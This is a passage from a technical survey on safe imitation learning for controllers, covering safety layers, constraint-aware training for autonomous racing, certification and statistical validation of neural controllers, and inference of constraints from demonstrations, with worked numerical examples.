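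Geiger and Straehle also analyse whether the layer has to be present during training. Suppose the total variation distance between the trained imitator's state-action distribution and the expert's is at most $\varepsilon$. If training included the layer, the imitator's total cost over $T$ steps differs from the expert's by at most $2\varepsilon T$ times the largest cost of a single step. If engineers add the layer only after training, the difference can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$, up to a ceiling proportional to $T$.

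In one example, a learned copy of an expert driver occasionally gets too close to the car ahead. Without a safety layer, the copy drops back, as it learned to do in training. A safety layer added after training blocks the close approach and leaves moving to the side strip as the only safe action. The copy never encountered the side strip in training and has not learned how to leave it, so the car stays safe but no longer imitates the expert. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an expert who is always safe.

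Geiger and Straehle tested the method on about 1,500 recorded car journeys along a stretch of motorway. The learned controller drove one car while all the others followed their recorded paths. Ordinary GAIL crashed or left the road in 11–13% of runs, and a version with a collision penalty did so in 11–22%. With the safety layer, the controller did neither in any run, whether or not the layer had been used in training. Geiger and Straehle excluded starts that were already unsafe. They also ignored cars once they were behind the controlled car, so the result does not cover collisions from behind.

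The safe controllers strayed 26–32% further from the recorded drivers' paths than ordinary GAIL did. Including the safety layer in training reduced this distance by at most about 3% compared with adding it afterwards, so the theoretical advantage hardly mattered in this test. Computing the safe boxes took about 1.5 seconds per step on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for a moving car.

### Learning the safe set from laps that fail

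Projection layers still have to run alongside the copy, and they need the state. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, use the state only during training, so the finished copy can drive from a camera image and velocity measurements. They minimise

$$\lVert \pi_\theta(y) - \bar u\rVert^2 - \lambda \log \hat p\big(\hat f(x, \pi_\theta(y))\big),$$

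where $y$ is what the copy observes. One network, $\hat f$, predicts the next state, and another, $\hat p$, estimates the probability that a state is safe. If $\hat p$ is 0.99, the penalty is $0.01\lambda$, and if it is 0.5, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$. Unlike the squared distance, this penalty already acts inside the safe set and can keep the car away from the edge.

To train $\hat p$, the method needs examples of safe and unsafe states. Every state on a successful lap is safe, because the car went on to finish. States on a failed lap are harder to label, since the car may have been safe until shortly before the crash. Cao and colleagues discard a state from a failed lap if it lies between nearby safe states (in the convex hull of those within a radius $\rho$), and label the remaining states from failed laps as unsafe.

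Suppose successful runs of the pole densely cover tilts up to 0.7, and a failed run passes through 0.5, 0.6, 0.74 and 0.83. The method discards 0.5 and 0.6 and labels the other two unsafe. The label for 0.74 is wrong, since full correction could still have saved the pole, but this mistake only makes the copy more cautious. A large $\rho$ can cause a more dangerous mistake. If successful laps pass a narrow obstacle on both sides, a crash state in the middle lies between safe states, so the method discards it. Cao and colleagues suggest reducing $\rho$ as safe data accumulate.

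In a simulated race, a copy that drove from camera images completed 50 consecutive laps after about 80 rounds of training. Without the safety term, no copy completed more than ten. The successful copy averaged 5.665 seconds per lap, 18% slower than the expert. Performance varied widely from round to round, and the researchers stopped training when a copy completed 50 laps for the second time. All the test runs began from the same position, so the 50 laps do not show how the copy would drive from other starting points.

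### Alternating imitation and correction

Adding a penalty to the imitation loss forces every training step to serve both aims. Cao and Borrelli separate them. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Take one gradient step on the ordinary imitation loss.
2. Compute the copy's action at each training state and use the filter to find the nearest safe action.
3. Take $K$ gradient steps that move the copy's actions towards these safe targets.

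With *fixed targets*, the safe actions from step 2 stay the same until the next round. With *refreshed targets*, the method recomputes them before every gradient step in step 3. The finished copy runs without a filter.

In the earlier example, the demonstrated action is $-0.07$ and the limit is $-0.118$. Suppose the imitation step in each round covers a tenth of the distance to the demonstrated action, and each safety step covers half the distance to the limit. With one safety step per round, the action settles at about $-0.1136$, the same as under the penalty of weight 10. With three it settles at about $-0.1173$, and with eight at about $-0.11798$. Adding safety steps therefore reduces the violation without requiring a smaller imitation step.

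The targets matter because one set of weights determines the actions at every state. A very simple network, for example, might have to output the same action at two states. At state A, safety requires $-0.118$ or lower, while at state B every action is safe. After an imitation step, the output is $-0.07$. The fixed targets are $-0.118$ for A and $-0.07$ for B, so the output moves to their average, $-0.094$, and stays there however many safety steps follow. With refreshed targets, B's target moves with the output because any action is safe there. Only A still requires a correction, so the output approaches $-0.118$. The drawback is that the action at B also changes, although safety doesn't require it.

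Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the refreshed version makes the copy's actions at the training states approach their safe sets. The theorem requires that:

- the training data stay fixed, and the set of safe actions at each state is convex, with an exact nearest-action projection;
- each imitation step moves the actions roughly as a direct step towards the demonstrations would, with a relative error $\kappa < 1$ apart from an error that dies away;
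- each safety step moves the actions roughly towards their targets, with a relative error $\kappa_S < 1$, and always covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance;
- the violation after each imitation step stays bounded, and the number of safety steps per round grows without limit.

If also $\kappa + \kappa_S < 1$, the distance between the copy's actions and the best safe actions eventually falls to at most

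$$\frac{\kappa + \kappa_S}{1-\kappa-\kappa_S}\,d_\star ,$$

where $d_\star$ is the root-mean-square distance from the demonstrated actions to the nearest safe ones. With $\kappa = \kappa_S = 0.1$, for example, the bound is a quarter of $d_\star$. If all demonstrated actions are safe, the copy reproduces them exactly in the limit.

Increasing $K$ in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds is enough, because each safety step shrinks the violation by at least a constant factor. The fixed-target version has a similar guarantee, but only if the network can reproduce every target exactly.

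Cao and Borrelli tested the theory on a problem with a known optimal solution. A network planned 20 steps for a point mass with limits on its position, speed and acceleration. The best plan without constraints broke these limits at about 70% of the training states. Training with a penalty of weight 10 left violations in 49% of test episodes, and raising the weight to 1,000 reduced that to 1%. The alternating method left violations in at most 1% of episodes for all three schedules tested, with fewer gradient steps. In a variant where only 1.5% of the states needed correction, over 93% of each safety block's effect fell on states that did not need it, and further safety steps brought no improvement.

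### The racing study

The main test was a simulated car race with an MPC expert. Training used DAgger, so the copy increasingly controlled the car while the expert labelled the states the car reached. Cao and Borrelli tested the finished copies without a filter, from 120 starting positions for each training run. An episode lasted up to 80 seconds or 12 laps and counted as a violation if the car left the track limits or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

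| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Mean lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 |
| Penalty at its best weight, 0.1 | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 |
| Penalty of weight 10 | 149 of 720 (20.7%) | 5.209 |
| Penalty of weight 10, with as many filter calls as alternation | 41 of 720 (5.7%) | 5.192 |
| Primal-dual, final weight about 19 | 46 of 360 (12.8%) | 5.178 |
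| Alternating, fixed targets | 44 of 720 (6.1%) | 5.142 |
| Alternating, refreshed targets | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 |

The refreshed version had about a sixth of the violation rate of the penalty method at its best weight, and its laps were as fast as plain cloning's. Its seven violations all came from two of the six training runs. When Cao and Borrelli gave the penalty method the same number of filter calls, it still had almost six times as many violations, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.009$). But the two methods used different optimisers for the safety loss, which may account for part of the gap.

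The alternating method also has a weight, which sets the size of its safety steps. It violated the limits in 13 of 1,080 episodes at weights of 10 and 100, but in 137 of 1,080 at weights of 1 and below, compared with 98 for the penalty. Cao and Borrelli explain that the smaller safety steps did not finish the correction within the 300 rounds of training. The alternating method's lap times barely depended on the weight, so an engineer can choose a large one without making the car slower.

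The theorem does not explain the result, because racing violates its conditions. The filter changed the copy's action at only 6–7.5% of the states used for the safety steps. Between 88% and 95% of the squared change in the copy's actions fell on states that needed no correction, so $\kappa_S$ was about 0.94 or more. As in the example with states A and B, suppose a network has to output the same action at several states, here 15, and only one needs correction. Then 14/15 of the squared change is unnecessary, and $\kappa_S$ is 0.97.

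Cao and Borrelli traced the benefit of the safety steps to the data. They took all the states and expert labels that DAgger had collected during a run that alternated imitation with safety steps, and trained new controllers on them by plain cloning, without safety steps. These controllers violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, close to the 9 of 360 for controllers trained by alternation with the same number of safety steps. Controllers cloned from the data of a run without safety steps violated the limits in 110 of 360. The safety steps had changed how the early controllers drove and therefore which states they visited, and the expert's actions in those states were safer to imitate. Constrained training worked here much as trajectory perturbation does, by changing the data, so the benefit may not appear when the recordings are fixed and the controller cannot collect new states.

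### Safe at the training states

A copy that takes a safe action at every training state can still be unsafe elsewhere. The copy trained on tilts up to 0.1, for example, lets the pole fall after the gust. Every allowed action is safe at its training states, so all the penalties above are zero or nearly zero, and no safety step would change the copy. Training alone would not correct the error, but a projection layer that stays in place after training would.

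The safety loss requires a safe set but no expert, so engineers can apply it at additional states. Cao and Borrelli drew half of the states in each safety step from a separate bank. Suppose the pole's training includes a tilt of 0.75, where only full correction is safe. If the copy interpolates linearly between $-0.07$ at a tilt of 0.1 and $-0.15$ at 0.75, it applies about $-0.119$ after the gust. The tilt falls to 0.481 and keeps falling, and the copy recovers from every tilt below 0.75.

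The choice of extra state matters because an action can be safe for one step and still leave the copy in a state it cannot handle. At a tilt of 0.7, the safety loss requires an action of only $-0.09$, because that is enough to keep the next tilt at 0.75. A copy that interpolates to this value applies $-0.083$ after the gust, and the tilt grows until the pole falls.

Training can instead check complete runs. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, start from a backup controller known to be safe and add a neural network that initially outputs zero. Their method, SCPO, then improves the combined controller in small steps:

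1. Try an ordinary training step and measure the safety of the resulting controller in a set of test scenarios.
2. Use this result and those of recent trial steps, with an assumed limit on how sharply safety can change, to estimate which combinations of the steps are safe.
3. Choose the combination closest to the ordinary training step and test it.
4. If it fails, assume that safety changes more sharply and return to step 2.

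SCPO accepts a controller only if it passes the safety tests, so a harmful demonstration cannot make it accept one that fails them. In a small experiment with a malicious expert, SCPO rejected the unsafe updates and still improved the controller.

For the pole, the backup controller could be $u = -0.7x$ and the careless demonstrator $u = -0.1x$, both within the motor's limits. Training would lower the gain from 0.7 towards 0.1. If the tests cover every starting tilt in the safe set, SCPO should stop at a gain of 0.2 or slightly above, since the tilt grows at any lower gain. In practice, SCPO tests only a chosen set of safety-critical scenarios, so a controller can pass every test and still be unsafe, as with trajectory repair.

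## When can the safety of a copied controller be proved?

A safety proof has to cover every state in a region, including those that tests never visit. For copied controllers, the usual proof starts with an expert that stays safe even when its actions are off by a small amount. If the copy's actions always stay within that amount of the expert's, the expert's guarantee also applies to the copy, because the copy's error acts like a disturbance to the expert's action.

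### How much error the expert tolerates

In the scalar example, any outward error by the expert at the edge of the largest safe set would take the pole out of the set, so suppose the engineer chooses the smaller set $|x| \le 0.6$. At 0.6, full correction brings the tilt to 0.57, so the correction can be up to 0.03 too weak and the pole will still stay in the set. More generally, if the expert applies full correction at an edge $c$, the margin is $0.15 - 0.2c$.

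The data give the expert's action only at recorded states, so we have to bound the copy's error elsewhere indirectly. Suppose the error is at most 0.01 at the recorded states, and the copy's action changes by at most 0.7 per unit of tilt, the same as the expert's steepest slope. The expert applies full correction everywhere near the edge, so at a distance $r$ from a recorded state, the copy's correction is at most $0.01 + 0.7r$ too weak. The table shows how far the edge may be from the nearest recorded state.

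| Edge of the set | Margin for action errors | Largest allowed distance to a recorded state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.028 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | No distance is small enough |

One recorded state at each edge is enough to prove the set $|x| \le 0.6$ safe. If the copy applies at least $-0.14$ of correction at 0.6, then at a smaller tilt $x$ its correction can be weaker by at most $0.7(0.6 - x)$. The next tilt is at most

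$$1.2x - 0.14 + 0.7(0.6 - x) = 0.28 + 0.5x \le 0.58,$$

and the same holds on the negative side. Between the two edges, the copy may differ from the expert as much as the slope limit allows. Its errors can compound and take the pole far from the expert's path, but they cannot take it out of the set.

A copy that meets these conditions may still imitate the expert poorly. For example, a straight line from $0.14$ at a tilt of $-0.6$ to $-0.14$ at a tilt of $0.6$ meets all of them. After the gust to 0.5, it reduces the tilt only to 0.42 in five steps, while the expert reaches 0.128. Wind also reduces the margin. A steady push of 0.02 leaves a margin of 0.01, and the training error takes up all of it.

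### A barrier-function expert

Cosner and colleagues prove a general version of this argument in continuous time. Their expert starts from an ordinary controller, which may be unsafe, and picks the nearest action $v$ that satisfies a tightened barrier inequality:

$$\nabla h\cdot(f_1 + f_2 v) - \varphi\lVert \nabla h\cdot f_2\rVert^2 - a - b\lVert v\rVert \ge -\alpha(h).$$

Without the three subtracted terms, this is the usual condition for a control barrier function. The term with $\varphi$ allows for action errors and is larger where the action affects $h$ more. The terms with $a$ and $b$ allow for changes in the dynamics and in $h$ between a recorded state and the system's actual state.

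The copy must meet three conditions:

- Every point on the edge of the safe set is within a distance $r_1$ of a recorded state.
- At the recorded states, the copy's action differs from the expert's by at most $M_e$.
- Within a distance $r_2$ of the edge, the copy's action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. This limit applies to the camera and the network together.

The proof takes any state near the edge and compares it with a recorded state at most $r_1 + r_2$ away. The copy's action there differs from the expert's recorded action by at most

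$$E = L(r_1 + r_2) + M_e .$$

If the action influences $h$ with strength $s = \lVert \nabla h\cdot f_2\rVert$, this error can lower the rate of change of $h$ by at most $sE$, while the expert's margin raises it by $\varphi s^2$. The difference, $\varphi s^2 - sE$, is never below $-E^2/(4\varphi)$, whatever $s$ is. The copy may therefore let the system slip slightly past the original edge, but it cannot leave the set

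$$h(x) \ge \alpha^{-1}\!\left(-\frac{E^2}{2\varphi}\right).$$

The published bound has $2\varphi$ where the algebra would allow $4\varphi$, so it is valid but looser than necessary. With $\varphi = 2$, $\alpha(h) = h$ and $E = 0.1$, the published bound lets $h$ fall to $-0.0025$. Control theorists call this property *input-to-state safety*. Under bounded action errors, the system stays in an enlarged version of the safe set, and the enlargement shrinks to zero as the errors do. The enlarged set must not reach the failure set, so the designer has to leave space between the safe set and the failure set.

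Recording states on the edge of the safe set is enough because a system that moves continuously cannot leave the set without crossing its edge. A discrete-time system could jump across the edge, but the limit on the slope prevents this in the scalar example. Cosner and colleagues recommend also recording states inside the set if the copied controller should resemble the expert there.

The theorem does not limit the size of the action, so a real motor may be too weak to satisfy the tightened inequality.

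### The pendulum and the car

Cosner and colleagues tested the idea in two simulations. In one, the copy balanced a pendulum using its angular velocity and a picture of it. In the other, the copy drove a simplified car using only the driver's view. Both copies used an image network with about 3.4 million parameters. The training states formed a grid on the edge of the safe set, spaced 0.01 apart for the pendulum and 0.1 apart for the car. The copies stayed in the safe set from every starting state tested, although their paths differed clearly from the expert's. The lowest values of $h$ were 0.028 for the pendulum and 0.030 for the car.

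These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover them. Cosner and colleagues say that the car's safety terms are probably much smaller than the proof requires, because the necessary constants are hard to estimate and would make the expert very cautious. For the pendulum, they scaled $a$ and $b$ by the sampling distance $r_1$ alone, but the theorem requires $r_1 + r_2$.

The tests were also short. The pendulum runs lasted one second and the car runs three seconds, apart from one 15-second drive. All the three-second car runs began with the same heading. The simulated camera had no delay, and no test included a disturbance or different lighting.

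### Checking the copy by sampling

A network's slope is hard to bound, so Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, estimate from sample runs how often the copy stays within the expert's tolerance. Their expert is an MPC controller that remains safe if every action is wrong by up to $\eta$. An error now affects all the later states in the plan, so the constraints become tighter with each planned step, whereas tube MPC tightens them by a fixed amount. The method works as follows:

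1. Choose $\eta$ and design the robust MPC controller.
2. Solve the MPC problem at many states and train a network on the results.
3. Run the network from random starting states until it reaches a small set around the target, in which a simple linear controller is safe.
4. Compare the network's action with the MPC action at every state on each run. A run passes if the difference never exceeds $\eta$.
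5. Calculate a lower bound on the probability that a new run would pass. Retrain the network if the bound is too low.

If a share $\tilde\mu$ of $p$ independent runs passes, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

$$\mu \ge \tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}$$

with confidence $1 - \delta$, where $\mu$ is the true probability of passing.

Hertneck and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. The allowed error $\eta$ was 0.0051, about a quarter of one per cent of the coolant flow's range. The error stayed within this limit throughout 99.87% of 34,980 runs. The remaining runs, about 45, exceeded it at some point but did not necessarily violate a constraint. With $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is 0.0087, so at least 99% of new runs should stay within the limit, with 99% confidence.

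Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound when each run either passes or fails. An exact binomial calculation for the same runs gives about 99.8% instead of 99%. This margin is useful because Hertneck and colleagues added runs until the bound was high enough, but the stated confidence strictly applies only when the number of runs is fixed in advance.

The network needed 3 milliseconds per action. MPC needed 0.71 seconds, which is too slow for the reactor's time step of 0.1 seconds. But the whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. Training used 1.6 million MPC solutions on a fine grid, with 1,600 intervals along each axis. Adding a third state variable at the same resolution would require about 1,600 times as many solutions. The design of the expert also matters. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an earlier robust MPC method would have allowed an error of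 at most $10^{-41}$ in this problem, which no trained network could achieve.

The 99% figure applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as in validation. For example, the copy trained on tilts up to 0.1 would pass every run that starts in that range but still let the pole fall after the gust.

Even with the right starting states, a statistical bound allows rare faults. Suppose a copy matches the expert at all tilts between $-0.6$ and 0.6, except between 0.599 and 0.6, where it pushes outwards at full strength. One starting state in 1,200 then leads to a fall, so the copy easily meets a 99% requirement. By the exact binomial calculation, 459 runs without a failure establish that requirement with 99% confidence, but 459 runs of this copy would all succeed about two times in three. Cosner and colleagues' slope condition rules out such a sudden change. A deterministic proof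 for the network would fail on this copy because it must cover every state.

### Certifying the network itself

*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) proves safety from the copy's own weights, so the copy need not stay close to the expert. The method assumes linear dynamics and searches for a quadratic function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ that decreases at every step. If one is found, a system that starts in the ellipsoid $V(x) \le 1$ stays there and eventually settles at the target. If the ellipsoid also lies inside the constraint set, the copy is safe from every starting state in the ellipsoid.

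Safety is difficult to prove for a network because it contains many curved activation functions, such as tanh. Yin and colleagues enclose each curve between two straight lines and prove that $V$ decreases for every function between those lines.

In the scalar example, suppose the copy is $u = -0.15\tanh(5x)$. For tilts up to 0.6, its action lies between $-0.249x$ and $-0.75x$, so the next tilt lies between $0.45x$ and $0.951x$. The tilt therefore shrinks by at least 4.9% per step, and $|x| \le 0.6$ is forward invariant. If the range extends to 0.75, the linear bounds on the action allow the tilt to grow by a factor of 1.0002 per step, and the proof fails.

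Training combines the imitation loss with a reward for a larger ellipsoid. It alternates between fitting the network to the expert's actions and finding a certificate, with a growing penalty on any mismatch between the two. In a lane-keeping example with four state variables, putting more weight on the ellipsoid's size increased its volume by about 10% but made the copy less accurate. In an aircraft example, the copies had larger certified regions than the expert, which an argument based only on closeness to the expert could not show.

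The proof has narrow limits. The examples had two to four state variables and networks of at most 32 neurons. The computation needed to find a certificate grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, which grows quickly as neurons are added. Yin and colleagues do not consider errors in the dynamics model. Their pendulum example allows angles up to 2.5 radians, where the linear model overstates the effect of gravity more than fourfold, so the proof applies to the model and not to a real pendulum.

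Training also stopped while the network and its certificate still differed slightly, by 0.17 for the pendulum in the paper's matrix norm. To complete the proof, an engineer should keep the trained network fixed and solve for a certificate once more. That problem is convex and much easier than the original.

### How far verification had scaled by 2026

Newer programs can check nonlinear dynamics and larger networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tries to prove an inequality $F(x) > 0$ for every state in a box. The program calculates a linear function that lies below $F$ throughout the box. If that function's lowest value there is positive, the inequality is proved for the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again on each part.

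Splitting a range of states can make even very crude bounds tight enough for a proof. Suppose we want to prove that the copy $u = -0.15\tanh(5x)$ never takes a tilt between 0 and 0.6 to a next tilt above 0.6. Combining the highest tilt in this range, 0.6, with the weakest correction, zero, gives an upper bound of 0.72 on the next tilt. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because no single state has both values. If we split the range at 0.3, the same calculation gives at most 0.36 for the lower half and 0.584 for the upper half, which proves the claim.

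To certify a learned controller with a barrier function $h$, a verification program checks that the barrier inequality holds at every state where $h$ is non-negative. It can also check whether an action within the actuator's limits satisfies the inequality, which can reveal a barrier function that would work only with an unlimited motor. The program may return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". If it finds a state that violates the inequality, that state can be used as a new training example.

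Li and colleagues explain that older solvers often scale poorly or work only for particular kinds of network, while their own program can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports using similar bounds to verify much larger networks than an older class of logical solvers could handle.

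The number of state variables remains a greater obstacle. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and its certificate together for a quadrotor model with ten state variables in 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certificate concerns *contraction*, meaning that the system's trajectories draw closer together over time. The method calculates the possible range of every entry in a matrix and checks $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, while a direct approach would need more than $10^{30}$. But each additional state variable doubles the number of checks.

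The way a condition is written can also determine whether a proof of it succeeds. Harapanahalli and colleagues give two equivalent formulas for a quantity that must not be positive. For the same range of inputs, simple interval bounds put the first formula between $-5.75$ and 1.5 and the second between $-5$ and 0, so only the second completes the proof.

The quadrotor result does not yet prove safety in the sense used for safe sets, because Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the system stays in the certified region. Some simulated flights left the region before returning. They also placed no limits on the control inputs. The controller did not imitate an expert, although the same kind of check could apply to a copied controller.

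Two other papers describe similar limits. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tested a faster verification method on six simulated systems but warns that the computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables and can become impractical. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still describes training and certifying a controller together as challenging.

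### What an engineer can check with a camera

These verification programs require a formula for the complete loop from one state to the next. If the controller receives images, that loop includes the camera and everything in front of it. A simulator's renderer might provide such a formula, but none exists for a real scene. Cosner and colleagues' image networks also had over a thousand times as many parameters as the certified quadrotor controller, which had about 3,000, judging by its layers.

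Their theorem avoids this formula, but some of its conditions are hard to check with a real camera. An engineer can measure the training error $M_e$ if an external tracking system provides the true state, which the expert also needs. The spacing of the recorded states is just as easy to measure, but making it small enough may require a great many images. With only ten positions along each dimension, covering the edge of a ten-state system's safe set would take about a billion images. Recording them on a real robot would also mean operating it at the edge of the safe set.

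The slope limit $L$ is the hardest condition to verify. Comparing the copy's actions on neighbouring images gives only a lower bound on $L$. If an obstacle comes into view from behind a corner, the image and the action may change abruptly between two recorded positions. The theorem also assumes that each state always produces the same image. On a real robot, sunlight, dirt on the lens or a passing person can change the image while the robot's state stays the same.

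Statistical validation can test the camera, network and robot as one unit. The engineer counts runs with a safety violation instead of comparing the controller's actions with the expert's, so the method needs no model or slope limit. Completing 459 runs without a failure establishes 99% safety, as long as the starting states and surroundings represent those the robot will meet in use. Many robots can complete that many runs, but stricter requirements soon become impractical. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about 4.6 million runs without a failure.

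## Can constraints and safe sets be learned from demonstrations?

Many of the methods above need someone to define failure in advance, but people follow many rules without stating them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a motorway, where the safe gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Researchers therefore try to infer these constraints from the behaviour of experts who respect them.

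Constraints are hard to infer from safe demonstrations because these contain no violations. A state the expert never visits may be forbidden, useless for the task, or missed by chance. In the scalar example, demonstrations that stay within 0.1 of the centre look the same whether the pole counts as fallen at a tilt of 0.2 or 1.

### What a detour reveals

When the reward is known, the absence of some states from the demonstrations can be evidence of a constraint. Suppose a robot has to get from B1 to B5 on the grid below, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right, and each step has a reward of −1.

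| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | path | path | path | path | path |
| **B** | start | | | | goal |
| **C** | | | | | |

The direct route takes four steps, but the expert takes a six-step route through row A. If we know that the expert wants the shortest allowed route, at least one of B2, B3 and B4 must be forbidden. We can't conclude this without knowing what the expert wants, since the expert may just like row A.

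Even with a known reward, the demonstration doesn't determine which cells are forbidden. Seven combinations of forbidden cells in row B would explain the detour. A route through row C also takes six steps, so the expert could have chosen row A even if row C were allowed, and any of row C's five cells may be forbidden. Altogether, $7 \times 2^5 = 224$ sets of forbidden cells fit the demonstration. If the grid had a fourth row, a route through it would take eight steps, and the expert would ignore it whether it was allowed or not.

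Demonstrations of other tasks reduce the number of possible forbidden sets. If the expert goes straight down from A2 to C2, then B2 and C2 are allowed, which leaves 48 possible sets. If the expert then goes from A4 to C4 through column 5, B4 must be forbidden, because it is the only cell on the direct route. Eight sets remain, and neither trip shows whether B3 is forbidden.

Liu and colleagues explain that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraints.

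### Alternating between policy and constraints

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) makes this inference in a loop:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraints. At the start there are none.
2. Compare its behaviour with the expert's, and add constraints where the policy goes but the expert does not.
3. Repeat until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

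On the grid, the first policy takes the direct route, so the algorithm forbids B2, B3 and B4. The second policy can go through row A or row C at the same cost. If it goes through row C, the algorithm also forbids all five cells in row C. The final policy matches the expert, but the algorithm has forbidden eight cells when one would have been enough.

For continuous states, a common approach gives each trajectory $\tau$ a probability

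$$p(\tau) \propto e^{r(\tau)}\prod_k \phi(x_k,u_k),$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its total reward and the network $\phi$ estimates, between 0 and 1, how likely each step is to be allowed. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the demonstrations more probable. Ruling out any trajectory that the expert did not take always achieves this, so training on probability alone would end up forbidding everything else. ICRL methods therefore look for a minimal set of constraints that explains the data. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, note that an exact search for this set is intractable.

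They also object to judging a whole trajectory by the product of its steps' $\phi$ values. If every step of a 100-step run has $\phi = 0.99$, the product is only 0.37, so the run looks unsafe even though each step is almost certainly safe. But a doubtful step with $\phi = 0.5$ only halves a trajectory's probability, and 0.7 units of extra reward can offset that.

### SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states with suspicion

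Papadopoulos and Vouros instead propose SafeQIL, which evaluates individual steps. It receives the task reward at every step, but no safety costs or examples of unsafe behaviour. It also has to act in the environment during training, so in practice it needs a simulator.

A discriminator $\phi(x)$ estimates how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. SafeQIL then replaces the task reward $r$ with a mixture:

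$$R(x,u) = \phi(x)\,r(x,u) + (1-\phi(x))\log\phi(x).$$

With a task reward of 1, a familiar state with $\phi = 0.9$ yields a reward of 0.89 and an unfamiliar one with $\phi = 0.1$ yields $-1.97$. SafeQIL learns the expected total reward of each action from these rewards. At unfamiliar states, it also penalises any estimate above the value of a similar demonstrated state, which discourages the policy from leaving familiar states for a large predicted reward. If the policy has already left, actions that lead back receive more reward than actions that lead further away. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, also used the task reward but compared the policy with the expert only at demonstrated states.

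The printed rule for finding a similar state selects the demonstrated state with the *lowest* cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. The intended measure is probably cosine distance. But both measures compare only the directions of two vectors, so in the scalar example they would treat tilts of 0.1 and 0.7 as identical.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and no demonstration incurred any safety cost. They compared SafeQIL with reinforcement learning that ignored safety and with several other methods, including VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. The table gives averages over three training runs.

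| Task | Cost, SafeQIL | Cost, VICRL | Cost, no constraints | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 34.2 | 63.0 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 21.9 | 11.4 |
| Circling within boundaries | 29.3 | 5.5 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 70.1 | 34.7 | 299.3 | −3.8 | −14.1 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 57.2 | 55.8 | 245.4 | −0.6 | −9.1 | 7.5 |

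SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30–92% compared with training without constraints. VICRL, which infers constraints explicitly, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although the paper concludes that SafeQIL consistently has lower safety costs than such methods. On the pushing task, the difference between the two is much smaller than the variation between training runs. SafeQIL earned more reward than VICRL on those three tasks, but on the last two, both methods earned negative rewards, far below the human's.

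Tests with parts of SafeQIL removed are also less favourable to the method than the paper suggests. On the goal-reaching task, removing the limit on unfamiliar states' values lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0, and keeping the limit but no longer basing it on a similar state lowered the cost to 30.3. Costs varied much more between runs without these parts, so they may make training more consistent, but there is no evidence that they make the average policy safer.

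SafeQIL does not resolve the ambiguity in the grid. Its discriminator learns which states resemble those in the demonstrations, so it penalises the unvisited cells of row C as well as a forbidden cell in row B.

### OSIL learns from bad examples

Unsafe trajectories provide the evidence that safe demonstrations lack. Drivers sometimes run red lights, for example, and someone can mark those recordings as bad without defining a cost for every moment of every drive. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use a small set of such *non-preferred* trajectories and a large mixed set whose safety varies. Both sets must show good task performance. OSIL receives neither rewards nor costs, and it learns entirely from recordings:

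1. Train a cost model that assigns each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. A non-preferred trajectory should have a higher total cost than one from the mixed set.
2. At the same time, train the model's encoder to represent state-action pairs from the same short stretch of a trajectory similarly.
3. Learn a function $Q_c(x,u)$ that predicts the total future cost if the policy takes over after action $u$.
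4. Train the policy to imitate the mixed set while keeping the predicted cost low.

For the comparison in step 1, the model converts two total costs $C_N$ and $C_U$ into a probability that the non-preferred trajectory is worse:

$$p = \frac{e^{C_N}}{e^{C_N}+e^{C_U}}.$$

Costs of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. Training pushes this probability towards 1 for every pair, even though some trajectories in the mixed set are as unsafe as the non-preferred ones. The comparison is still right on average if the mixed set is safer overall.

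The policy minimises

$$-\log \pi(u\mid x) + \alpha\, Q_c(x_0,\pi(x_0)),$$

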